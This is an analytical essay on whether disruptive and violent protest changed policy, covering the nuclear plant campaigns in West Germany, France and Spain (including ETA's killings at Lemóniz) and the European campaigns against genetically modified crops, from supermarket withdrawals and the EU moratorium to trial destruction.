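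The government could not easily ignore these divisions, because state branches had real influence over West Germany's national parties, and a party could shape policy in the states it governed. The cabinet postponed its revised energy programme, and when it adopted the programme in December 1977, it lowered its aim from as much nuclear power as possible to as much as necessary. It also made approval of new capacity depend on a workable plan for radioactive waste, a condition that federal and state leaders set out in a joint declaration in September 1979.

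West German authorities issued no construction licences for nuclear plants from July 1977 to July 1982. The pause did little for the campaigns that had helped cause it, because companies eventually finished almost all the projects they had already begun, including Brokdorf. But it limited later construction, and the industry started and completed only three more projects after the years of crisis.

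Kolb presents this as a success for the disruption mechanism. The order of events partly supports him, since the parties avoided the subject during the election campaign and were openly divided over it within months of the clashes. But some of the changes he credits to disruption fit the timing less well. Parliament tightened the atomic energy law in August 1976, before the Brokdorf permit. The declaration on waste came two years after the last licence, so it better explains why the pause lasted than why it began. The court suspensions of 1977 and weak demand for electricity also held the industry back.

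Electoral pressure also came partly after the pause had begun. Green lists first stood in state elections in 1978. They won few votes, but within ten months they had changed the outcome of several elections, at the expense of parties in government. In 1977 the two governing parties had not yet suffered such losses, but fear of them could have been enough, since the parties already knew that nuclear power split their voters. The actual losses then made it riskier to resume licensing.

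Several causes probably acted in sequence. Mass disruption made the issue impossible to avoid and exposed disagreement within the governing parties. Courts and licensing officials then had less political backing to press ahead, and the growing Green vote and the unsolved waste problem prolonged the delay. The evidence doesn't show whether weak demand would have caused a pause without the protests, or how long any pause would have lasted.

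### Why the French movement collapsed

France had a large movement earlier than West Germany. About 15,000 people rallied against a planned nuclear plant in 1971. After the government announced its huge reactor programme in 1974, opponents staged sit-ins, occupied sites and occasionally destroyed equipment. The government responded by speeding up construction. It also decided to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, at Creys-Malville, east of Lyon.

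The first big demonstration at Creys-Malville, in July 1976, drew about 20,000 people and went well. A second, in July 1977, drew two to three times as many but ended in a violent confrontation with the police in which one demonstrator, Vital Michalon, died. Kolb writes that the movement lost much of its credibility and never fully recovered. It could no longer attract crowds on the same scale, and its radical fringe turned to more disruptive and even violent tactics. National debate faded, and the government did not change course.

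Events at first resembled those at Brokdorf, with a large crowd, a fight with police and a damaged public image. Three differences explain why the consequences diverged.

The most important factor was conflict among elites. The Socialists, the major French party closest to the movement, were divided over nuclear power. They could agree to attack the profits that private companies made from it, but not to oppose it on environmental grounds. As a result, no governing party had a split that the movement could use. In West Germany, by contrast, the dissenters belonged to the two parties in power.

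French opponents were also less of an electoral threat. They stood in elections but won too few votes to worry the large parties. Those parties turned the dispute into a familiar one between left and right, about who should own the nuclear industry and profit from it. Voters could therefore stay loyal to a party without deciding whether the reactors should exist. West German parties had argued about state involvement in the industry in the early 1970s, but by the late 1970s the argument was about nuclear power itself.

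Finally, the German movement kept its mass base. Violence at Brokdorf caused bitter arguments in Germany too, and the movement split into factions. Some turned to sabotage, while others went to court, challenged the industry's scientific claims or helped to found green parties. People who would not risk another battle with police could still take part, which probably helped the movement to survive, although Kolb does not test this. French opponents had fewer alternatives, because their courts rejected nearly every case and their political parties gave them little access.

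This makes it hard to say whether violence destroyed the French movement or exposed how few alternatives it had. Peaceful crowds had already failed to shift the government, so a peaceful protest at Creys-Malville might have kept the campaign alive without changing the nuclear programme. The movement did not collapse completely, since local resistance continued at Plogoff until the planned plant was cancelled in 1981.

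### Did violence help at Brokdorf?

The argument that violence was a cause rests mainly on timing. The peaceful protest at Wyhl remained a regional matter, while the violent one at Brokdorf became a national issue. Newspapers increased their coverage after spectacular demonstrations, and the governing parties' disagreements became serious in the same period.

But Brokdorf differed from Wyhl in other ways. The authorities had hidden the permit until the police were in place, which gave people a grievance about democratic procedure as well as about reactors. The first demonstration also drew 10,000 people to a sealed-off site, which might have made national news without a fight. Kolb groups occupations, mass confrontations and sabotage together as disruption, so his comparison cannot separate the effect of the fighting from that of the crowd's size.

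Creys-Malville is stronger evidence against a simple link between violence and policy change. It had more demonstrators and serious violence, yet French policy stayed the same. The German result makes more sense if the clashes attracted attention and the party splits then led politicians to make a concession. Even then, the violence threatened the movement's unity and public appeal just as politicians were becoming receptive.

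### Killings and a moratorium at Lemóniz

Lemóniz is a harder case, because people were killed and the plant never opened. The electricity company Iberduero began building it in 1972, under the Franco dictatorship, about 20 kilometres from greater Bilbao. Work started without the required municipal licence and on land reserved for rural use. Iberduero planned three more plants in the Basque Country and Navarre.

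The Lemoiz nuclear plant faced widespread peaceful opposition. Residents' associations and experts formed a commission in 1976 to keep the Basque coast free of nuclear plants, and their objection to the project gathered at least 50,000 signatures. Serra Riera (2026), in *La central nuclear de Lemoiz y la formación del ecologismo vasco (1972-1987)*, puts the crowd at a march that August at 30,000 to 60,000, and at one in Bilbao in July 1977 at 150,000 to 200,000. Counts varied widely. For a rally near the site in March 1978, the provincial government reported 6,000 people and the organisers 250,000. Local committees later organised blackouts and refused to pay electricity bills, but construction continued throughout the protests.

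ETA, which was fighting for Basque independence, joined the opposition to the Lemóniz plant uninvited in 1977. By 1982 it had carried out 246 attacks in its campaign against the plant, most of them on electricity substations and pylons, according to López Romo (2025) in *El abrazo del oso*. Five people died. Bombs killed three workers at the plant in 1978 and 1979. In February 1981 ETA murdered the chief engineer, José María Ryan, a week after kidnapping him and demanding that Iberduero demolish the plant. In May 1982 it murdered his successor, Ángel Pascual.

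Both murders stopped work at the Lemoniz plant. Iberduero suspended construction after Ryan's death and cited the murder as its reason, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Power company bows to terrorist demand*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* reported that staff stayed away under threat until about a week before Pascual was killed. Meanwhile, the Basque government, the central government and Iberduero were completing an agreement to start the plant. After the second murder, a Basque government spokesman insisted that the project would go on, but Auñamendi Eusko Entziklopedia's *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant* records that the workers dispersed and work stopped completely.

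The Socialists won the national election that October, and their moratorium ended work on five of the seven reactors then under construction. The American Nuclear Society's *Spain's Nuclear History* lists the five as two at Lemóniz, two at Valdecaballeros and one at Trillo.

That list is the main evidence against crediting ETA, because it includes reactors in other regions and ETA's campaign was aimed at Lemóniz. The Socialists had turned against nuclear power before Ryan's murder, and the electricity companies were in deep financial trouble. Iberduero's president told shareholders in 1984 that interest and debt repayments took 75 of every 100 pesetas the industry billed. A government that wanted to cut the programme and rescue the companies had reasons to cancel unfinished reactors in any region.

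The moratorium does not fully explain why Spain abandoned Lemóniz in particular, however. Its reactors were ready to run, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Spain*, yet Spain completed Trillo 1 and Vandellós 2. The danger to staff is an obvious possible reason, but Lemóniz also had irregular permits and faced deep local hostility, so the choice does not prove that ETA forced the government's decision.

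The killings may have mattered most by delaying Lemóniz. In November 1980 activists thought the plant was about to start. If it had been operating by the time of the election, the moratorium, which covered new reactors, would probably not have applied to it. On this reading, violence caused the stoppages of 1981 and 1982, and the moratorium made them permanent once a government willing to abandon the plant came to power, so neither fully explains the result. This assumes that Lemóniz would otherwise have opened on time, but large reactor projects often slipped for technical and financial reasons.

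People on opposite sides of the violence have nevertheless credited ETA with closing the plant. López Romo interviewed Iñaki Gil de San Vicente, a radical nationalist who called the closure an unequivocal success, and José Ramón Recalde, a lawyer who left the movement over the killings. Recalde agreed that ETA had closed the plant but did not accept that this justified murder. Their agreement is weak evidence that ETA caused the closure, because neither man took part in the government's decision.

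Popular opposition had already stopped another Iberduero project without violence. The company announced a plant at Deba, on the same coast, in 1973. Residents collected signatures and held public talks, the town council objected in 1974, and the provincial government commissioned a technical study and used it to oppose the plant in 1976. Iberduero then withdrew. Serra Riera notes that the Basque Nationalist Party asked for a referendum on nuclear plants in 1977 but later backed Lemóniz. Deba's opponents won over local institutions before construction began, whereas Iberduero had already spent heavily at Lemóniz.

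ETA's campaign clearly damaged the movement it claimed to help. Ryan's murder provoked a general strike against ETA, the first in the group's history according to Auñamendi Eusko Entziklopedia, and some activists left the movement. Javier Olaverri, an anti-nuclear member of the Basque parliament, said that opponents of the plant had never been in a worse position to defend their ideas. Marchers had chanted support for ETA or its attacks at 42 of the 72 demonstrations for which López Romo found reliable reports, and the main anti-nuclear organisations never publicly condemned the group. A sociologist who had been active in the campaign recalled that the committees gradually lost everyone except a hard core that accepted ETA's lead.

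López Romo links the fall in turnout to the targeted murders that began in 1981, but his own figures show that turnout had already dropped from 60,000 people in April 1979 to 10,000 in May 1980. Fear may have kept people at home before 1981, since bombs had already killed workers by May 1980, and in June 1979 a civil guard shot dead Gladys del Estal, a protester at a peaceful sit-in in Tudela. People may also have grown tired after three years of marches.

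Public opinion on the plant was more divided than the marches suggested. In a 1981 survey, 37 percent of Basques wanted to stop Lemóniz for good. Another 37 percent would let it run, most of them only on conditions such as control by Basque institutions, and the rest had no opinion or gave no answer. Without a comparable earlier poll, it is unclear whether the killings had changed anyone's mind. Serra Riera reports that the anti-nuclear committees were still the most trusted party to the dispute that year, which suggests many people distinguished them from ETA.

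The committees were less sure of their independence. At an assembly in July 1983, with the plant at a standstill, members described a crisis that had lasted more than a year. They blamed it partly on the loss of a common goal and partly on the growing role of armed struggle, which they said had taken away their autonomy.

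## How did opponents of genetically modified crops close the European market?

Opponents of genetically modified crops had more places to intervene than opponents of a nuclear plant, who had to stop one project at one site, usually with a government behind it. A modified crop had to get past regulators, ports, food manufacturers and shops before it reached consumers, and from 1996 European campaigners targeted all four. By the end of 1999 the big supermarket chains had removed modified ingredients from their own-brand food, and the European Union (EU) had stopped approving new modified crops.

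### From the first shipments to the 1999 halt

EU law had required a risk assessment for every release of a genetically modified organism since 1990, but the requirement did little to slow the industry in the mid-1990s. The European Commission, the EU's executive, thought genetically modified crops were important for Europe's competitiveness and saw no need for special labels. In 1996 the EU approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive weedkiller.

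British shoppers did not seem worried at first. In the summer of 1996, only a few months after the mad cow scandal broke, the British company Zeneca sold tomato paste in cans labelled as genetically altered. The paste outsold every rival, according to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018).

The first American ships carrying Monsanto's soybeans arrived late that year. Traders had mixed the beans with ordinary soya, so buyers of processed food could not tell which kind they were eating. *Making Europe Unsafe for Agbiotech* (Levidow, 2009) describes how Greenpeace briefly blocked several ports with rubber dinghies, while a French newspaper warned of "mad soya". The blockades barely delayed the cargo, but they linked modified food to a scandal in which, according to the European Parliament, the Commission had hidden a health problem to protect the beef market. Protest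 spread well beyond the ports. *Measuring the Europeanization of the Anti-GM Movement* (2017) draws on 1,865 protest events in five countries and at European level between 1995 and 2009.

In January 1997 the Commission approved an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, although most national governments opposed it. The plant also carried a gene for antibiotic resistance, which some national experts feared could spread to dangerous bacteria. The European Parliament condemned the decision that April. Austria banned the maize, and Luxembourg and several other countries later restricted approved crops.

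Two governments that had led the push for approvals then changed course. In November 1998 France refused to authorise a modified oilseed rape that it had steered through the EU procedure. Greenpeace and another campaign group, Ecoropa, had challenged the maize in France's highest administrative court, but won only a partly favourable interim ruling. In Britain, official conservation advisers asked for a delay to weedkiller-tolerant crops, and in 1998 the government announced a three-year pause while researchers measured the crops' effects on farmland wildlife.

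The British supermarket chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would drop modified ingredients, and by spring 1999 its main rivals had followed. British press coverage of modified food peaked over ten days in February 1999, according to Birks (2000) in *GM Foods*. One dispute at the time concerned Arpad Pusztai, a scientist who lost his post after reporting that modified potatoes seemed to harm rats. Scientists argued over his methods, while campaigners presented him as a victim of commercial pressure.

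EU environment ministers, meeting in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999, rejected a French and Greek call for a formal moratorium, BioCentury reported in *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999). Most of them then signed one of two declarations with much the same effect, which are reproduced in a Danish parliamentary document, *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg promised to have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing modified products. Seven other governments promised to authorise nothing without proof that it was harmless. The German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the result "a de facto moratorium" but said ministers could not legally call it a moratorium, Down To Earth reported in *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

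No crop had won approval since April 1998, so the declarations confirmed a halt that had already begun. The EU agreed a stricter approval procedure in December 2000 and adopted it in 2001. This law was supposed to end the halt, but governments would not lift it until they had seen further proposals, according to a news report that the campaign site GMWatch republished as *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later found that the moratorium had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003, according to the US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

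### How far opinion moved

The EU's Eurobarometer surveys asked people whether modified food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) defined opponents as people who found it risky and answered no to the other three questions. Their share rose from 39 percent in 1996 to 53 percent in 1999.

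Those percentages cover only people whose answers fitted one of three common patterns, and by 1999 fewer than half of all respondents did. Among everyone interviewed, opponents rose only from 20 to 24 percent, while the two groups of supporters together shrank from 32 to 21 percent. Opinion turned against modified food more because support fell than because convinced opponents grew in number.

The table shows opponents as a share of people with one of the three patterns, next to each government's position in June 1999.

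| Country | 1996 (%) | 1999 (%) | Government's position, June 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51 | 81 | Suspend approvals |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 70 | Suspend approvals |
| Denmark | 57 | 65 | Suspend approvals |
| France | 46 | 65 | Suspend approvals |
| Italy | 39 | 51 | Suspend approvals |
| Austria | 69 | 70 | Strict precaution |
| Sweden | 58 | 59 | Strict precaution |
| Belgium | 28 | 53 | Strict precaution |
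| Germany | 44 | 51 | Strict precaution |
| Finland | 23 | 31 | Strict precaution |
| Spain | 20 | 30 | Strict precaution |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | Strict precaution |
| Britain | 33 | 53 | Signed neither declaration |
| Portugal | 28 | 45 | Signed neither declaration |
| Ireland | 27 | 44 | Signed neither declaration |

Public opinion only partly explains these positions. Opposition averaged 66 percent in the five countries that promised a suspension, compared with 46 and 47 percent in the other two groups. But opposition was no higher in Italy than in Germany, and Britain signed nothing even though opposition there had risen by 20 points. The second survey took place in November 1999, after the ministers had met, so some of the rise may have been a response to what governments and supermarkets had already done.

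### Why supermarkets gave way

Schurman (2004) argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that the structure of the food industry was a main reason the campaign succeeded. Seed companies sell to farmers, who sell to grain traders, who supply food manufacturers, who supply shops. Each business depends on the next buyer, so if shops refuse a product, that refusal can pass back to the seed company.

European supermarkets were well placed to start such a refusal. Two decades of mergers had left a few large chains that competed fiercely, often on quality. They had also built up own-brand lines. A complaint about one of these products damaged the whole chain's reputation, and the chain could change the recipe without asking anyone else. Suppliers of unmodified ingredients were easy to find, so the change cost little.

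The chief executive of the supermarket chain Iceland was a member of Greenpeace, but his rivals did not need to share his views to follow him. Once one chain advertised food without modified ingredients, any competitor that kept them risked losing customers for almost no gain. Gaskell writes that the other chains followed mainly to protect their competitive position, not because they thought the food unsafe. From 1998 the EU required labels on food with detectable modified content, which added to the pressure because chains had to change the ingredients or print a label that might put shoppers off.

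Their withdrawal then affected businesses and farmers further up the supply chain. Manufacturers changed recipes across Europe, including in countries where shoppers cared less. French farmers were allowed to grow insect-resistant maize, but few did because they did not know who would buy it. Some farmers outside the EU also avoided modified seed for fear of losing European buyers. In the late 1990s, some of the world's largest biotechnology firms cut their investment in agriculture, concentrated on a few crops or sold their farming divisions, according to the publisher's description of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*.

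The campaign did not reach animal feed. Europe went on importing modified grain for livestock, and labels did not show shoppers what the animals had eaten. In Spain, which was short of feed, buyers mixed modified and ordinary maize and paid farmers the same price for both. Modified varieties eventually covered about a tenth of the country's maize fields. This pattern supports Schurman's argument, because market pressure worked only where customers could see the product.

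There is better evidence that supermarkets feared losing customers than that they had lost them. Zeneca's labelled tomato paste had sold well at Sainsbury's, but in 1999 the chain gave up genetically modified food altogether, as Nettleton (1999) complained. British participants in Gaskell's focus groups took the supermarkets' retreat as proof that they had been right to worry, and said they had been eating unsafe food for years without being told. Some of the public hostility that seemed to justify the supermarkets' decision may therefore have come after it.

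### When the target has no shoppers to lose

This kind of market pressure needs customers who can switch products, and patients rarely choose their own drugs. German drug companies nevertheless pulled back from biotechnology after protests in the 1980s, before the movement turned to food. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) studied six of these companies from 1980 to 1990. The study ends in 1990 to separate the effects of protest from those of a federal law on genetic engineering that took effect the following year. It draws on 295 newspaper articles, nine hours of television footage, company documents and interviews with 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists.

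Weber and colleagues found that protest worked by affecting relations inside the companies, not through more obvious routes. There was no consumer boycott, the main shareholders rejected activists' resolutions, and the law that parliament passed in 1990 allowed most of what the movement opposed. Executives dismissed the activists' arguments in private as well as in public.

Public hostility weakened biotechnology's supporters within companies. A manager who wanted a new plant had to persuade colleagues from the chemicals or consumer divisions, who could now cite that hostility as a reason to wait. Some of them had their own motives, since chemists trained in traditional drug research stood to lose status to molecular biologists, and division heads were competing for money. Scientists also felt the pressure at home. A former head of research recalled that some of his staff did not tell their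 children what they worked on, because teachers would criticise them.

Protest also made investment riskier. Activists filed objections to building permits and sued over procedure. In the state of Hesse, a Green environment minister blocked permits for the drug company Hoechst until a later government restored them. Approval took a few months for one company in conservative Bavaria and at least four years for Hoechst in Frankfurt. One executive estimated that launching a drug a year late cut its total return by 30 percent, while overspending on development by half cut it by only 10 percent. A board that rejected the activists' arguments could still decide on financial grounds to invest elsewhere. In 1988 Hoechst's board decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany.

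The companies did not all react in the same way.

| Company | Exposure to protest | Board members with medical, drug or biochemical backgrounds, 1985–1989 (%) | Success in selling biotechnology drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehringer Ingelheim | Low | 65 | Higher |
| Boehringer Mannheim | Low | 49 | Higher |
| Schering | High | 32 | Higher |
| Hoechst | High | 17 | Lower |
| Bayer | High | 9 | Lower |
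| BASF | Medium | 8 | Lower |

Weber and colleagues argue that protest did the most damage in diversified companies, where executives could easily put the money into chemicals instead. Lack of expertise does not explain the difference, since Hoechst and Bayer held more biotechnology patents than most competitors. But the table also fits a simpler explanation in which protest hardly matters. The make-up of the board perfectly separates the successful companies from the others, while exposure to protest does not, and specialist drug companies might have done better even without protest. The evidence that protest had an effect therefore comes from the interviews and from decisions such as Hoechst's in 1988, which the board took to avoid costly delays and bad publicity. Even in those cases, protest mostly moved the investment abroad rather than stopping it, and drugs made abroad with the same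 technology sold in Germany without trouble.

### How a few governments bound the rest

Opponents of modified crops also benefited from the EU's approval procedure. A company applied to regulators in one country, who sent any favourable assessment to the other countries. If any country objected, the governments voted, and approval needed 62 of their 87 weighted votes. If they could not agree, the Commission could approve the crop. An approved crop could go on sale throughout the EU.

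The five governments that promised a suspension in June 1999 together held 30 votes, and 26 were enough to prevent a majority. The Commission could still legally approve crops without a majority, as it had done with the maize in 1997. It did not do so during the halt, although it said it had a clear legal duty to process the applications, more than a dozen of which were pending, according to BioWorld. The environment commissioner accused the governments of hypocrisy, as CORDIS reported in *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy*. The WTO panel attributed the halt to the five governments, the Commission or both, according to the summary that InforMEA published as *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006).

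Forcing an approval through would have achieved little anyway, because a country could still ban the crop on its own territory by citing safety. The EU's scientific advisers found no new evidence to support Austria's ban, but Mann (1999) reported for Reuters that the Commission was unlikely to sue soon. The WTO panel later found that none of the national bans it examined was based on the kind of risk assessment that trade law requires, but by then the bans had been in force for years.

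These rules favoured strict governments over permissive ones, because Austria could keep an approved crop out but Britain could not approve one alone. The British government objected in June 1999 that its existing safeguards were satisfactory, The Independent reported, but the halt applied to British farmers as much as to French ones. Companies and permissive governments that wanted approvals to restart had to accept tougher common rules. Food companies also wanted uniform rules, because they were selling the same products under differing national definitions of "non-GM".

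The new rules covered concerns that individual countries had raised first. Denmark had long objected that assessments ignored how weedkiller-tolerant crops would affect weedkiller use in the long term, and other governments gradually joined it. The British environment minister told parliament that the revised procedure covered indirect and delayed effects (Hansard, 1999). EU law came to cover harm to farmland wildlife partly on Britain's initiative, although Britain had opposed the suspension.

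Campaigners understood this structure, so Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth concentrated on countries that were already cautious, including Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg, and put their regulators in touch with critical scientists and papers. Activists told Schurman and Munro that the companies' applications were sketchy and easy to criticise. By 1998 requests for more data had nearly halted the approval system. The national controversies also broke out almost simultaneously, as Seifert (2006) shows in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, so the objections arrived together.

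Retailers had mostly withdrawn before the June meeting, and both groups of ministers cited the need to restore public and market confidence as a reason for their declarations. That is direct evidence that market pressure and public opinion influenced the decision. But approvals had stopped over a year earlier, when only the supermarket Iceland had announced a withdrawal, so supermarkets cannot have started the halt, though they probably made it harder to end.

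### Why American campaigns achieved less

British and American activists ran similar campaigns against the same companies. Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, conclude that the British movement effectively closed its market to genetically modified crops, while the American one had a negligible effect. By about 2001, genetically modified varieties made up more than half of American soybeans, a quarter of the maize and over 70 percent of the cotton, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology.

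The American food chain was harder to influence through retailers. Grain traders and processors were large and concentrated, while retailers were more dispersed and less exposed to consumer pressure. Foods with modified ingredients did not have to be labelled, so even worried shoppers could not easily avoid them. The companies that dominated the chain fought proposals to require labels.

The American government also gave opponents fewer openings than European governments did. American agencies judged the finished product, not the technique used to make it, and developers could often clear a new crop with a simple notification. Individual states had little say in federal decisions, so a sceptical state such as Vermont could not hold up approvals for the whole country as Austria or Denmark could for the European Union. In 2000 a modified maize approved only for animals turned up in taco shells,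 but Stephan (2012), in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*, notes that the discovery caused no lasting public alarm.

The American movement did win a few victories. Restaurant chains and catering companies told farmers that they feared campaigns against modified chips, and the modified potato disappeared from the market. Opposition also helped to shelve a modified wheat, and in 1999 Gerber, Heinz and Frito-Lay moved away from modified ingredients. These successes came where a few brand-conscious companies could reject an ingredient, the same situation that made British supermarkets vulnerable. They support the industry-structure argument better than the contrast between the two countries does, because the countries also differed in regulation, public opinion and much else.

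Timing probably mattered too. Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of modified crops in 1996 and 39.9 million in 1999, much of that area in the United States. By the time opposition grew there, American farmers and traders already depended on the crops, whereas European farmers had barely begun to plant them. The nuclear cases suggest the same lesson, since movements that had to prevent a first reactor did better than those that faced an established industry.

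### Scares, benefits, trade and distrust

Mad cow disease helped the campaign by damaging the credibility of official reassurances about food just before the soya arrived. Gaskell's results fit that explanation, since Europeans were neutral about growing modified crops but strongly opposed to eating them. But the scandal alone did not turn people against modified food. Zeneca's paste sold best in the months after the scandal broke. In the 1996 survey, only 33 percent of British respondents with a definite view were opponents, a smaller share than in Denmark, Sweden or Austria, although Britain was at the centre of the scandal. British opposition rose sharply later, during the campaign.

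Consumers also had little reason to want the products. The first modified crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but did not make food noticeably cheaper or better. Europeans were far more willing to accept medicines made with modified bacteria than modified food. Only 13 percent of those with a definite view opposed such medicines in 1999. Americans ate much the same crops without rebelling, so the lack of benefit cannot explain the difference between the continents. But it helps explain why supermarkets gave way so easily, since customers would not miss what they removed.

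Stephan finds little sign to support some economists' suspicion that European chemical companies pushed for the restrictions to keep selling conventional pesticides, or that farmers did so to keep out cheaper imports. Large European companies such as Bayer competed in the same seed markets as Monsanto, and some closed or moved research facilities because their home market collapsed. France's main farming federation wanted access to insect-resistant maize. Smaller farmers joined the opposition, notably through the Confédération Paysanne in France and the million-strong Coltivatori Diretti in Italy, but they worked alongside consumer and environmental groups and could not have set EU policy alone. The EU also left imports of modified feed open, which would be unlikely under a protectionist policy.

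Stephan's own explanation is cultural. Many Europeans associate farming with landscape, local food and national identity, so arguments that modified crops were unnatural or threatened traditional farming appealed to them more than to Americans. He points out that many Europeans were uneasy about the technology before the food scandals, and says campaigners exploited this unease more than they created it. His argument is more convincing about why the campaign's message worked than about where it worked, since he concedes that nobody has a good explanation for the muted debate in Spain and Portugal despite their strong food traditions.

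Long-standing attitudes also cannot explain why the EU was still approving crops in early 1998 but had stopped by that summer. Between the first shipments and 1998, a food scandal, unlabelled imports and an organised campaign came together, and no study can fully separate their effects. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* (2007) attributes the outcome to this kind of unusual combination, and calls that outcome a rare achievement in EU policymaking that changes in world farm markets would make harder to sustain.

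## What did destroying crop trials achieve?

Before a company can sell a genetically modified crop, researchers grow it in open fields to test its performance and its effects on its surroundings. Some European campaigners lobbied regulators and supermarkets, while others wrecked these trials. By 2010 they had destroyed more than 100, according to *Fighting GM crop vandalism with a government-protected research site* (2013). That count looks low. In *Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities*, Doherty and Hayes (2012) report that British activists alone claimed to have destroyed or damaged 91 of the 476 farm-scale trials the British government ran between 1999 and 2003. French activists destroyed about half of all trials each year from 2004 to 2007.

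Raids on crop trials ranged from open protest to assault. In August 2007, 58 people tore up a Monsanto maize trial at Poinville, south-west of Paris, at seven in the morning while police looked on. They gave the officers a list of their names and showed their identity cards. They belonged to the Faucheurs volontaires (volunteer reapers), a campaign founded in 2003 whose roughly 7,000 members promised in writing to act nonviolently and answer for their actions in court. In Germany, masked raiders attacked two trials at night in July 2011. Farming Monthly's *Field trials with GM potatoes and wheat destroyed* reported that they overpowered the guards, in one case with bats and pepper spray.

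| Country | Usual method | Scale | Research afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Open, in groups that accepted trial | About half of all trials each year, 2004–2007 | The last field trial ended in 2013 |
| Britain | Mostly secret, at night | 91 of 476 farm-scale trials, by activists' count | Occasional trials, some of which activists attacked |
| Germany | Night raids, sometimes with assaults on guards | About half of all trials in 2009 | Trials fell from 80 in 2007 to 16 |
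| Switzerland | One large masked raid in 2008 | About 30 percent of the plants in one trial | Trials continue on a guarded public site |

### Effects on commercial planting

France offers the best case for the tactic, because after a decade of crop destruction its government banned the only genetically modified maize that farmers were growing. But official doubts predated the destruction. Members of the Confédération Paysanne, the small farmers' union, and green activists destroyed their first trial in June 1997. The prime minister, Alain Juppé, had already refused to allow insect-resistant maize that February, according to *The GMO case in France* (2014) by Kuntz, a plant scientist and fierce critic of the activists.

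Destroying trials did not deter farmers from growing modified maize either. The area planted grew from 493 hectares in 2005 to 21,200 in 2007, while activists were wrecking half the trials and some commercial fields and grain stores. French buyers didn't want the maize, so farmers sold it to animal breeders in Spain.

Planting stopped in France because of a political bargain. Nicolas Sarkozy won the presidency in 2007 as the only candidate who had not publicly opposed modified crops. He then wanted environmental groups to join a national consultation, and Kuntz writes that over the summer they secured a promise that cultivation would end. In January 2008 sixteen activists, including the farmers' leader José Bové, went on hunger strike to make the government keep its promise. After nine days it agreed to suspend the modified maize's licence.

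Doherty and Hayes credit the crop-pullers with pushing modified crops to the top of the agenda. This is plausible, since the crops dominated the consultation. But Austria had banned a modified maize years earlier without a comparable campaign of destruction, so the raids probably affected when France acted more than whether it would. French courts annulled France's ban in 2011 and again in 2013, but ministers renewed it each time, and in 2014 parliament passed a law against growing modified crops.

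The evidence from the other countries is weaker. In March 2004 the British government was ready to license a modified maize from Bayer, but the company dropped it after more than 50 protests against it in the preceding months. Those protests took many forms, so it is hard to tell what uprooting plants added. Swiss voters approved a moratorium on commercial cultivation in 2005, three years before the big raid there.

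### Effects on research

Public scientists suffered at least as much as companies. *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010), from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, cites a list by Kuntz of more than 70 attacks on academic or government research, most of them on field tests of safety. In one French case, researchers had planted wallflowers among modified oilseed rape to see whether genes would pass between the two. Activists cut the plants down before they could set seed, according to GRAIN, a group that supports small farmers and defended the raids.

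The German raiders of 2011 attacked a project that aimed to make safety assessment cheaper. Inge Broer, a scientist on the project, said that approval could take ten years and cost more than €10 million, which only large corporations could afford. Cheaper tests would have let smaller plant breeders compete, so the raid harmed potential rivals of the corporations whose dominance opponents complained about.

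It is harder to say how much research the raids prevented. European researchers notified authorities of 1,687 trials between 1991 and 2001, but only 868 over the next 17 years, according to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*. The paper attributes the drop to vandalism and stricter regulation. The closed market is another likely cause, since companies had little reason to test crops they could not sell. The clearest link between the raids and a company's decision is the case of Limagrain, a French seed company. In 2007 it said it would end its research on modified crops in France if the destruction continued, and it later moved its trials out of Europe. But France's last trial, of poplar trees, ended in 2013 because the agriculture minister never answered a request to extend it.

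Continuing crop trials in Switzerland required expensive security. In June 2008 more than 30 masked activists threatened researchers at a wheat trial near Zurich and destroyed about 30 percent of the plants. The organisers added a double fence, barbed wire, motion sensors and a round-the-clock guard with a dog. Bernauer, Tribaldos and colleagues (2011), in *Government regulation and public opposition create high additional costs for field trials*, calculated that for every euro spent on research, another 78 cents went to security. Regulation added a further 31 cents for biosafety measures and 17 cents for official supervision.

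Bernauer and colleagues warned that further Swiss trials were unlikely without protected sites. The government created one with a planned budget of €600,000 a year, and it opened in March 2014. Researchers who use the three-hectare field no longer pay for its security. Agroscope, which runs the site, reports in *Protected Site* that it hosted six long-running trials of crops such as apples, potatoes and wheat in its first seven years. Agroscope (2025) has since announced a test there of barley with a deactivated gene. The raid made research more expensive without ending it. Agroscope worried more about the cultivation moratorium, because applied research has little point if farmers can't use the results.

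### Effects on the law

Doherty and Hayes's *Having Your Day in Court* records 27 prosecutions for crop destruction heard by French courts between 1998 and 2011. Judges in Orléans, Versailles and Chartres acquitted activists, accepting the argument that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm, but appeal courts reversed all three acquittals. Most defendants received fines or short suspended sentences.

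According to Noisette (2011), in *FRANCE*, parliament also made crop destruction a specific offence within six months of the 2008 ban. The law raised the maximum penalties for destroying research crops. The raids continued, and in 2012 the opposition politician Cinieri, in *Question N° 7350*, told the justice minister that activists had carried out several dozen in the previous two years.

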